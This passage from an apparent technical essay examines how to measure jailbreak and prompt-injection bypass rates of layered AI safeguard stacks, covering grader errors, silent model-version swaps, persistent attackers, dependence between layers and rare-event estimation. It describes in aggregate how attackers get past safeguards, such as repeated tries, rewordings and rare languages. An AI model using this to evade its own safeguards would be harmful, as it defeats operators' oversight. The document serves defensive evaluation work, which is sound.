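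A developer can instead test the safeguards against an attacker's method. One trial might be a week of work by an expert who knows which layers are present and can send 10,000 queries. The bypass rate would be the share of such weeks that produce a working attack. Different experts would still try different prompts, but each trial includes the search for a weakness. The resulting bound covers attackers with similar skill, knowledge and resources. It may not hold for stronger ones, and it goes out of date when attackers invent new methods.

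### When the grader is wrong

At low target rates, testers need a more accurate grader than most experiments require. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader gave different verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of judgements, even though both judgements in a pair used the same prompt and random sampling was switched off. They therefore took the majority of five judgements. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader flagged 69% of the responses that the researcher labelled as successful attacks, and 85% of the responses it flagged had that label. Most of the sample consisted of responses that were difficult to grade automatically, so the grader is probably more accurate overall.

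If a grader recognises 69% of bypasses, the bound is 4.3/n, and a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 43,000 attempts instead of 30,000. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight graders on the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 as successful attacks. Four of the graders give a sense of the range:

| Grader | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Bound with none recorded |
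|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 3.2/n |
| GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict | 9 | 8 | 3.7/n |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 5.3/n |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 11/n |

Some of these errors come from different definitions of harm. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. The human labels are also one person's judgement. The success rate depends on the cutoff too. Wan and colleagues got 4.6% when they counted harm scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

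Missed bypasses weaken the bound, but false alarms can make it almost impossible for a test to record zero bypasses. The HarmBench classifier had the lowest false alarm rate, at 0.6%. If it graded 30,000 responses, it would raise about 180 false alarms, while a stack exactly at a target of 1 in 10,000 would let through about three real bypasses. A stack with an input classifier produces fewer responses to grade. In the three-layer example, the input classifier stops 95% of attempts, which leaves about 1,500 responses and nine false alarms. Even at that rate, nearly every run without a real bypass would appear to have at least one.

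Testers can catch false alarms by having people check every flagged response. That doesn't find the bypasses the grader missed, but using several graders can help. In Wan and colleagues' data, the 122 responses flagged by at least one of the eight graders included at least 45 of the 48 successes. Testers should also measure how many successes the graders miss by giving the graders responses known to be harmful.

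A grader model with safety training may refuse to judge a harmful response. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the grader refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks. A tester who counts refusals to grade as safe results could therefore report that no attacks succeeded when the grader had refused to judge the ones that did.

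### Whether users get the same stack

According to Daniels and Tudor, the result of a failure-free software test applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware and under the same pattern of use. These conditions are hard to meet for a stack whose models run on another company's servers.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the provider used Claude Opus 4.8 instead for 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in one set and 32% in another.

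If the same thing happened in a test of 29,956 attempts, only about 16,600 would reach the intended stack. With no bypasses, the bound for that stack would be about 1 in 5,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. The bound for a particular attack type could be weaker still if the other version handled most attempts of that type.

Versions of a model can differ substantially in how many harmful actions they miss. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, counting referrals to a human as catches. Part of that gap may come from how Yang collected the verdicts, since an earlier set recorded under the same 4.6 version had 38 misses. Tests therefore need to use the same models, instructions and settings as the deployed stack. Yang recommends recording which model answers each call, so that testers can discard or repeat calls answered by the wrong one. Developers also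 need to keep these records after deployment, because the provider may change the model.

Attack success also depends on how the model is used. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which the coding result would not have predicted.

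### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The 63% chance of at least one bypass in a year's 10,000 independent attempts also applies to a single attacker who tries 10,000 times. For N attempts and a bypass rate p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one bypass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that 1 request in 100 succeeds on 1% of tries and the other 99 never succeed. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of success. If any of the 100 answers would be enough, the attacker can try each request 100 times, and the chance of success is 63% again. The danger from repeated tries therefore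 depends on whether the attacker needs one particular answer.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% success rate per attempt. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some of the attacks evidently had a much lower chance of success than others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation by giving each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For large N, the share of requests still unanswered after N tries falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have success rates near zero. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5.

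The test of the beta model covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack and two language models. A simpler method estimated each request's success rate from 100 tries, then applied the formula for independent tries. It underestimated the success rate after 1,000 tries by 12 percentage points on average, largely because it assigned a rate of zero to any request with no success in the first 100 tries and so predicted that the request would never succeed. The beta model's average error was 1.7 percentage points. In one case, the measured success rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6%, compared with predictions of 77.2% from the simpler method and 89.4% from the beta model.

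Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works best on the first try is not always the one that works best over many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but better by the 15th. A developer who wants to measure the risk from persistent attackers therefore has to test repeated tries directly, counting the attacker's whole budget as one trial. Fitting the beta model to a few tries takes less testing, but it requires some successful attacks, and there may be none against a strong stack.

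An attacker sometimes succeeds just by sending the same prompt again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B. A single response agreed with the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, so testing each prompt once would have misclassified the other 7.5%. Responses can still vary with random sampling switched off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts that way, 6.3% of the responses changed because the software had grouped the prompts differently for processing.

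### The same errors in a product estimate

Multiplying per-layer results has all the same problems, but some are easier to manage. Related attempts reduce the effective sample size of a layer's test just as they do for the whole stack, but a layer test may need only a few hundred attempts, so it is easier for the tester to write each one separately. A developer who changes one layer needs to remeasure only that layer's rate, provided that the layers fail independently and the change doesn't affect what the other layers receive.

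False alarms also distort the product of per-layer results much less than they distort an end-to-end result. In the three-layer example, a grader that wrongly flags 0.6% of stopped attempts as bypasses raises the measured rates from 5%, 10% and 2% to about 5.6%, 10.5% and 2.6%, and the product from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. Using the same grader on every attempt in an end-to-end test would give about 60 times the true rate. Missed bypasses distort the product more. If the grader recognises 69% of bypasses in each of three layer tests, the product is about a third of its correct value, while an end-to-end test would give 69% of the true rate. A test of an input classifier can avoid this error, because the tester needs to know only whether the classifier blocked the harmful prompt.

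Mismatched attacks are a greater risk when multiplying per-layer results, because each layer's rate may come from a different attack type. Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filter let through none of the prompts with machine-optimised strings, and their guard model let through 19% of the attacks from the second search. Multiplying 0% by 19% predicts that no attack will get through both layers. But the second search succeeded in 24% of attempts against the filter alone and 22% with no safeguards, so the filter gave no measurable protection against the attacks that got past the guard.

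## Whether the independence assumption can be tested more cheaply

A developer who wants to multiply per-layer results could first check that the layers fail independently. If the check took only a few thousand attempts, the developer could skip the tens of thousands that an end-to-end test needs for a low target rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that this approach can't work for software with several versions when the required failure rate is very low. Their argument, adapted from Miller, applies even more directly to a safeguard stack.

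### Why the joint rate has to be measured

Butler and Finelli's example is a life-critical system that runs three versions of a program and takes a majority vote. It fails if at least two versions fail on the same input. If P₁₂ is the probability that versions 1 and 2 both fail, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three do, then

system failure rate = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

Each joint failure rate equals the product of the versions' individual failure rates plus a term for their dependence. If the versions are independent, these terms are zero, so an engineer can calculate the system's failure rate from individual rates that are high enough to measure.

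To justify dropping the extra terms, the engineer has to show that they are negligible compared with the target. But the system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair can fail together more often than the system fails. If the system must fail less than once in a billion runs, each pair must also fail together less than once in a billion runs. Confirming this by testing takes about as many runs as testing the whole system.

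Assuming independence can greatly change the estimated risk of failure. Suppose each of the three versions fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. Under independence, the probability of a system failure within an hour is 3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600, or about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put it anywhere from 0 to about 1%. Their upper figure counts every failure of a single version as a system failure. Because the system fails only when at least two versions fail in the same run, the true maximum is about 0.5%, which is still 500,000 times the figure under independence.

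Butler and Finelli left open one possibility, that someone might find a formula for calculating the system's failure rate from quantities that moderate testing can measure. They thought this unlikely because the formula would have to include information about how the versions fail together.

A safeguard stack fails only if every layer fails, so for two layers the formula has a single term, the joint bypass rate P₁₂, which is also the bypass rate of the whole stack. If neither layer changes what the other receives, sending the same attempts to both and counting those that pass both is already an end-to-end test.

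### Two layers that each miss 1%

Suppose two layers each let through 1% of attempts, so the product is 1 in 10,000. A tester sends 3,000 attempts to both layers and finds none that gets past both. The zero-failure bound on the joint rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the product. Under the formula for two correlated layers, a correlation as high as about 0.09 is consistent with this result.

The chain rule shows why 3,000 attempts provide so little evidence. Only about 30 of them pass the first layer, and only those 30 test the second layer on attempts the first has missed. If the second layer stops all 30, its conditional bypass rate could still be as high as 9.5%, compared with 1% under independence.

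The next table gives the number of shared attempts needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than a given multiple of the product. The tests allow enough joint bypasses so that independent layers pass at least 90% of the time.

| Claim about the true rate | Highest correlation allowed | Joint bypasses allowed | Shared attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 times the product | 0.09 | 1 | 4,700 |
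| At most 5 times | 0.04 | 3 | 15,500 |
| At most twice | 0.01 | 17 | 127,500 |
| At most 10% above it | 0.001 | about 940 | 9 million |

The first row is also a direct test that the stack's bypass rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the third row is a direct test that it is below 1 in 5,000. A developer who has run either test can report that bound without multiplying per-layer results.

Cheaper testing lowers the cost of both tests equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the output checks can be trusted.

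### Whether records for each layer help

A test that records how each layer handled every attempt gives more information than a count of bypasses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, asked whether this information can tighten the bound for a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. They found that the answer depends on the Bayesian prior. With a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for such data because it simplifies the calculation, the channel records do not change the estimate for the system.

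They then tried a prior that takes the channels' own failure rates as known, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and treats every possible joint rate as equally plausible. In their example, the channels fail 10 and 5 times in 10,000 demands but never together. Without the individual channel records, there is a 95% probability that the joint rate is below about 1 in 3,500. With them, the bound falls to about 1 in 5,600, because each failure that the other channel survived is evidence against overlap. That is still about 360 times the product of the two rates, which is 1 in 2 million.

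Independent channels with these failure counts would fail together only 0.005 times on average. Independence therefore also predicts the absence of joint failures, which Littlewood and colleagues interpret as a sign of negative correlation.

Another problem with this prior is that the median estimate of the joint failure rate rises, from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,400, when neither channel fails during the test. If the channels' failure rates are fixed, a run with no failures is more likely when they fail on the same few demands, so a clean run raises the estimated overlap. The method is therefore least useful for strong layers, which may produce no failures in a test of practical size.

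### Extrapolating from weaker layers

A tester could measure the dependence between layers that fail often and assume that the same relation holds when they fail rarely. Butler and Finelli object that someone would have to verify the relation at low failure rates in many systems, which takes far more testing than measuring one system directly.

They illustrate the danger with versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would produce about nine failures of each version, but would have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

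Even if the correlation stayed the same at all failure rates, measuring it precisely enough would take almost as many attempts as testing end to end. When two layers are independent, the correlation estimated from n shared attempts typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. If each layer misses 1% of attempts, the correlation must be no higher than 0.01 to keep the joint miss rate within about twice the product. Getting a 95% upper limit that low takes about 27,000 attempts, however often the layers fail. If each layer misses 0.1%, the limit has to be 0.001, which takes about 2.7 million attempts. End-to-end tests with no joint misses would need about 30,000 and 3 million attempts to show that the joint rates are no higher than the products.

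In Yang's data, the correlation changed. On the 87 harmful actions in the cloud set, the extra rules reduced the rule layer's misses from 46 to 29. Its correlation with each of the four judges rose, in one case from −0.01 to 0.08 and in another from 0.18 to 0.27. The number of joint misses stayed the same for every pair. The sample is small, but differences in difficulty between actions would produce this pattern. Developers often fix the easy misses first, and other layers are also likely to miss the hard ones that remain.

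Experience with earlier stacks is similarly weak evidence that a new stack's layers are independent. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform-prior formula for future attempts to a development method that has always succeeded, and find that a short record leaves a real chance of failure next time. They make the same objection to relying on past projects whose versions showed little dependence. By this formula, nine earlier stacks with independent layers would give a tenth a 91% chance of having them too, provided that it resembled the others. That resemblance is also hard to judge, because nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

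### Different mechanisms and separate models

Engineers often assume, without measuring, that hardware parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for physical faults if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and enough electrical isolation. But design faults come from human reasoning, and separating the parts does not stop designers from finding the same cases difficult.

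Yang found that a text pattern and a language model share fewer misses than two language models do, but we can't conclude that their correlation is below 0.01 just because they work differently.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) identifies a special case in which multiplication is valid. Its motivating example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and an assessor might plausibly believe that its design was perfect, meaning it would never fail however long it was used.

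Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, so the probability of system failure is at most p × q. Multiplication works here because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a demand that is hard for the complex channel doesn't make the simple one any more likely to be imperfect.

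With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1%, the bound is 1 in 100,000, but a particular system could fail more often. In the 1% of cases where the simple channel is imperfect, the system might fail on 1 demand in 1,000.

An assessor who is unsure of p and q also has to consider whether the two uncertainties are related. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer is careful. If it is, p is 0.02% and q is 0.2%, and if it isn't, p is 0.18% and q is 1.8%. The averages are still 0.1% and 1%, but the average of p × q is 1.64 in 100,000, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

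Few AI safeguards could qualify as the simple channel. A classifier that lets through 1% of attempts is certainly imperfect, and so is a rule layer that misses 13%. A better candidate is a restriction that makes the harmful action impossible, such as withholding a permission the agent needs for it. The developer would have to argue that the restriction covers every route to the harm and contains no mistakes.

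Using a different model for each layer is a weaker precaution. Yang's judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the four other judges when referrals counted as misses, and the highest was with the OpenAI judge. The DeepSeek judge's correlation with the rules was only 0.06.

Layers that share no model can still miss the same attempts, as Yang's rules and judges did on the outside team's code snippets. When referrals counted as catches, Yang attributed 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses to difficulty. Under the stricter count, one of the three pairs remained significantly associated after a similar adjustment for difficulty.

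### Testing for near-independence

A test with few joint misses would often fail to detect dependence, so the near-zero correlations between Yang's rules and judges don't show that these layers are independent. Yang therefore also ran an *equivalence test*, which requires evidence that any dependence is small. The tester first sets a range of values close enough to independence for practical purposes, and the pair of layers passes only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it.

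Yang measured dependence by the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1, and the accepted range was 0.5 to 2. For layers with low miss rates, an odds ratio of 2 means that the joint miss rate is about twice the product of the layers' miss rates, so passing would have been a useful result. The table shows the results with referrals counted as catches. The odds ratios for the three Claude judges follow from the published counts.

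| Judge paired with the rules | Joint misses | Odds ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2.19 | 0.31–10.02 |
| Claude Haiku | 9 | 1.19 | 0.56–2.32 |
| Claude Opus | 7 | 0.86 | 0.37–1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet | 10 | 0.72 | 0.36–1.35 |

No pair passed the test. The first three had too little data to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth had enough data, but its interval extended below 0.5. When referrals counted as misses, its interval was 0.51 to 1.59, just inside the range, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for testing four pairs.

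Yang had also planned a second test, which a pair would pass if its correlation was below 0.30, the lowest value in an earlier study of jailbreak safeguards. All four pairs passed. To check the test, Yang ran it on pairs of judges known to be dependent. The pair of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had decided beforehand to discard the 0.30 bound if a dependent pair passed, and did so.

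GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 560 actions and Claude Sonnet missed 95. With miss rates that far apart, the correlation between their misses can't exceed 0.27, even if Sonnet misses every action that GPT-5.5 misses, so the pair could not have failed a test with a limit of 0.30. A limit on the correlation therefore means little unless the tester also reports the highest value that the layers' miss rates allow.

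Yang fixed both bounds after seeing the odds ratios from an earlier set of verdicts, so the plan wasn't blind. But Yang kept the main range even though one of those odds ratios was already outside it.

### When a layer hardly ever fails

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that correlations became unreliable when few attacks succeeded. On Llama-2, attacks with no safeguards succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, and the three correlations between repeated runs of the same search were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, they had only the 0.50 figure, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight of the 21 pairs then exceeded.

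The guard model was even harder to assess because it let through only about 1% of attacks on Llama-2. The correlations between its results on repeated runs were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. If a layer lets nothing through, its correlation with other layers is undefined.

Two layers can also have a low correlation when one fails every time the other does. On Vicuna, the guard model let through 3% of attacks and the filter for improbable text let through 72%. Their correlation in the same-behaviour comparison was 0.11, which looks close to independence, but it can't be much higher with those rates. The result is therefore consistent with the filter failing on every behaviour on which the guard failed. It isn't strong evidence of dependence either, because a filter that fails on 72% of behaviours would share most of the guard's few failures by chance.

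Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring dependence between effective safeguards as an open problem. A tester could loosen a strong classifier's threshold until it failed often enough to give a stable correlation, but would then have to assume that the correlation also held at the original threshold.

### What a small shared test can find

Finding that layers are dependent takes much less testing than confirming that they are independent. For two layers that each miss 1%, independence predicts only 0.3 joint bypasses in 3,000 shared attempts. Two or more would be surprising enough to reject it at the usual 5% level. The chance of seeing that many depends on the true joint rate:

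| True joint rate | Expected joint bypasses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 0.3 | 4% |
| Twice the product | 0.6 | 12% |
| 10 times the product | 3 | 80% |
| 50 times the product | 15 | almost 100% |

A few thousand shared attempts would therefore probably reveal that the product is too low if it is off by a factor of ten or more, but almost never if it is off by a factor of two. With stronger layers, the same test misses much larger errors. If each layer lets through 0.1% of attempts, the product is one in a million. Even if the true joint rate were a hundred times higher, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing no joint bypass in 3,000 attempts.

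Dependence tests can therefore refute the multiplied rate when bypass rates are moderate, but they can't confirm it when bypass rates are low. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about software experiments such as Knight and Leveson's. Those experiments showed that independence fails for programs with observable joint failures, but they could not have shown that it holds for extremely reliable programs. If the 3,000 attempts produce no joint bypass, the developer can claim a whole-stack rate below 1 in 1,000 for attacks like those in the test, but the 1 in 10,000 figure still depends on the independence assumption.

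## Ways to reach low rates with fewer whole-stack attempts

A developer who can't justify the independence assumption may also lack the resources to run 30,000 attempts against the whole stack. Several other methods need fewer attempts or fewer resources per attempt, but most replace independence with another assumption.

### Testing each layer on what the earlier ones let through

In staged testing, the tester sends every attempt to the first layer, then sends each later layer only the attempts that passed the earlier ones. This measures the conditional bypass rates that the chain rule needs. If the rates of 5%, 10% and 2% in the three-layer example are conditional rates, a test with 100,000 attempts goes like this:

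| Layer | Attempts received | Attempts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Model's refusals | 5,000 | 500 |
| Output classifier | 500 | 10 |

Ten bypasses in 100,000 attempts give an estimated bypass rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of 1.7 in 10,000. Staged testing is an end-to-end test carried out in steps, so running the same attempts through the whole stack at once would give the same result. Staged testing needs no assumption about dependence between layers. It only requires that each layer receive the same input in the test as it would in the assembled stack.

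With staging, the model answers 5,000 requests instead of 100,000, and a grader judges only those answers. If a classifier run costs a tenth of a cent and a graded answer costs 10 cents, the test costs about $600, compared with about $10,000 if the model answered everything. A deployed stack that blocks requests before they reach the model saves the same amount automatically. Staging helps more when the layers normally run side by side, or when a developer wants to compare several output classifiers. The tester can then reuse the 500 stored answers to test each classifier that wasn't trained on them.

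Staged testing doesn't save attempts, since someone still has to produce all 100,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last stage, where only ten attempts got through. To send one more attempt to the output classifier, the tester needs 200 more at the start. If the tester instead writes a few thousand new attempts that pass the first two layers, they may be a different mix from the 500 that got through naturally, and the output classifier may stop a larger or smaller share of them.

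### Making variants of the survivors

Multilevel splitting is a way of producing more survivors without changing the mix. Engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate small failure probabilities. The tester needs a score for how close each attempt came to a bypass, such as how suspicious a classifier found it. The procedure for a bypass rate of about 1 in 10,000 has four stages:

1. Draw 1,000 attempts from the attack distribution and keep the 100 with the best scores.
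2. Change those 100 slightly, again and again, until there are 1,000 attempts that all score above the first cut-off. Keep the best 100.
3. Do the same with the new survivors and the new, higher cut-off.
4. Make 1,000 attempts from the third set of survivors and count the bypasses.

Each of the first three stages selects the top tenth of the stage before. If about 100 of the last 1,000 attempts are bypasses, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. When a change produces an attempt below the cut-off, the tester rejects it and counts the previous attempt again. The rule for accepting changes also has to preserve the proportions of the original attack distribution, or the estimate applies to a different set of attacks.

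With 1,000 independent samples, an estimate of a 10% rate has a relative standard error of √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. The squared relative errors add across stages, so four such stages give a combined error of √(4 × 0.009), or about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 attempts to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 that precisely, 70 times the 4,000 samples used in the four stages.

The 19% error is a best case because it assumes the variants are independent. If the outcomes of ten variants of the same survivor have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect in each of the last three stages is 3.7, and the error rises to about 33%. That is still as precise as 92,000 plain attempts. But if the changes are so small that the variants are practically copies, the 4,000 samples contain no more information than the first 1,000, which have less than a 10% chance of including any bypass.

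A worse failure happens when the procedure misses a whole kind of attack. Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 is in a rare language and that a tenth of those get through every layer. Attacks in that language alone then give the stack a bypass rate of 1 in 10,000. The first 1,000 attempts have a 37% chance of including none in that language, and small changes to English attempts will never produce one. Even if the first stage includes one, the tester discards it unless its score is in the top tenth. If the score is misleading for that language, every repetition of the test will discard those attempts and give the same wrong answer. A plain test of 280,000 attempts would include about 280 in that language, of which about 28 would get through.

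Instead of independence, this method therefore assumes that the score rises on the way to every important kind of bypass, and that the changes can reach all of them. This is hard to guarantee for a stack whose layers give only yes-or-no answers. The tester could use the layers as stages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts pass the input classifier. The tester would turn those 50 into 1,000 that pass it, of which 100 get past the refusals, and then turn those 100 into 1,000 that pass both layers, of which 20 get past the output classifier. Ideally, these 3,000 samples give a relative error of 28%, which would take 130,000 plain attempts to match, but every sample after the first stage descends from just 50 attempts.

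*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied subset simulation to 12 language models, looking for wasteful answers instead of harmful ones. It used random prompts built from the vocabulary of a second model. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, answers about 2.3 in 10,000 such prompts with at least 6,000 tokens. The estimate used four stages, with length cut-offs of 492, 1,022, 2,243 and 6,000 tokens. It took 3,700 model runs, since the 100 prompts that passed each cut-off did not need to be run again.

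The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts but only about 30% of those in the fourth stage. Selecting for long answers also selected for prompts that pass the filter, which suggests the method could work on a real safeguard.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four cases, and each time its average over five runs fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates these comparisons covered, and warn that tied scores can bias the result. The source of the prompts affected the measured rate far more than sampling error did. Nemotron Nano 9B gave answers of at least 20,000 tokens to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.93% of those built from another model's.

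### Oversampling the dangerous cases

Importance sampling also concentrates the test on likely failures, but it changes the mix of attacks openly and corrects for the change. If one kind of attack makes up 1% of the attack distribution and 50% of the test, each bypass by that kind of attack counts as a fiftieth of a bypass. The estimate is correct on average as long as every kind of attack that can succeed has some chance of appearing in the test.

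*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early study of this approach in language models. It tested methods for estimating how often a very small model would choose one particular next token when given random input. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

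Importance sampling did best. The other methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or outputs and extrapolated to rare events. One of them split each internal state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples could yield more than four billion combinations. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, and multiplying per-layer results relies on a similar assumption.

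Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same small models without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often estimated a rate of zero because it never found an input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

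Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal values. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from one output to another. The recombination method did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimating is also safer for a developer who has to show that a bypass rate is low. Parulekar and Liu warn that some internal states their method finds may not correspond to any real text, and they do not regard it as a way to certify safety.

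*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often larger models give a harmful response to a fixed request. The method alters a model's internal activations to make it comply more often, then weights each response by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000.

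The same experiments show that testing a single response per request can miss many requests that can produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Even a precise estimate for one wording of a request can be a very poor guide to another wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful responses was about 1 in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

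A developer could extend this method to part of a stack by counting only harmful responses that get past the output classifier. The estimate would then cover the refusals and the output classifier together, including any dependence between them. The method would not help with the input classifier, because it varies the responses and not the prompts. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have. Instead of assuming independence, the developer would have to assume that the altered model gives every important kind of harmful response often enough to measure. If it rarely gives one kind, most tests will miss that kind and underestimate the rate.

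Testers can oversample prompts as well. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers could vary, and gradually learned which values led to wrong answers. In one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the same number in the same place. Sampling failure-prone values more often gave equally precise estimates with up to 156 times fewer runs. The method saved almost no runs on another problem, where the same model's failures were more scattered. Many of the other savings were by a factor of between one and five.

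Failures of a safeguard stack may also cluster, for instance in one language or one kind of disguise. But to weight the results, the tester has to know how common each attempt is in the attack distribution. Kim and colleagues knew this exactly because they generated the problems themselves, but nobody knows it for attacks that people will invent.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

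Another approach is to measure near misses and predict what a larger number of attempts would bring. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output. Most prompts have a tiny probability, but the highest one in a set tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, the rule for large n is

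−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the tester estimates C and k from the data. The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful output per try, and that 1 prompt in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-100 chance. On a base-10 scale, −log Q has fallen from 3 to 2. If each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds, the next two values are 1.33 and 0.89. The tester would predict that 1 prompt in 10,000 works about once in 22 tries, and that 1 in 100,000 works about once in 8. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each might not have produced any harmful outputs.

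Jones and colleagues fitted the rule to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

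For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but isn't very realistic. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

These errors limit what a developer can claim from a forecast. An error of a factor of 50 would turn a true rate of 1 in 200 into an estimate of 1 in 10,000, so a forecast can be as misleading as the product of per-layer rates. A forecast is more useful as a warning that failures will probably appear after release even though none appeared in the test.

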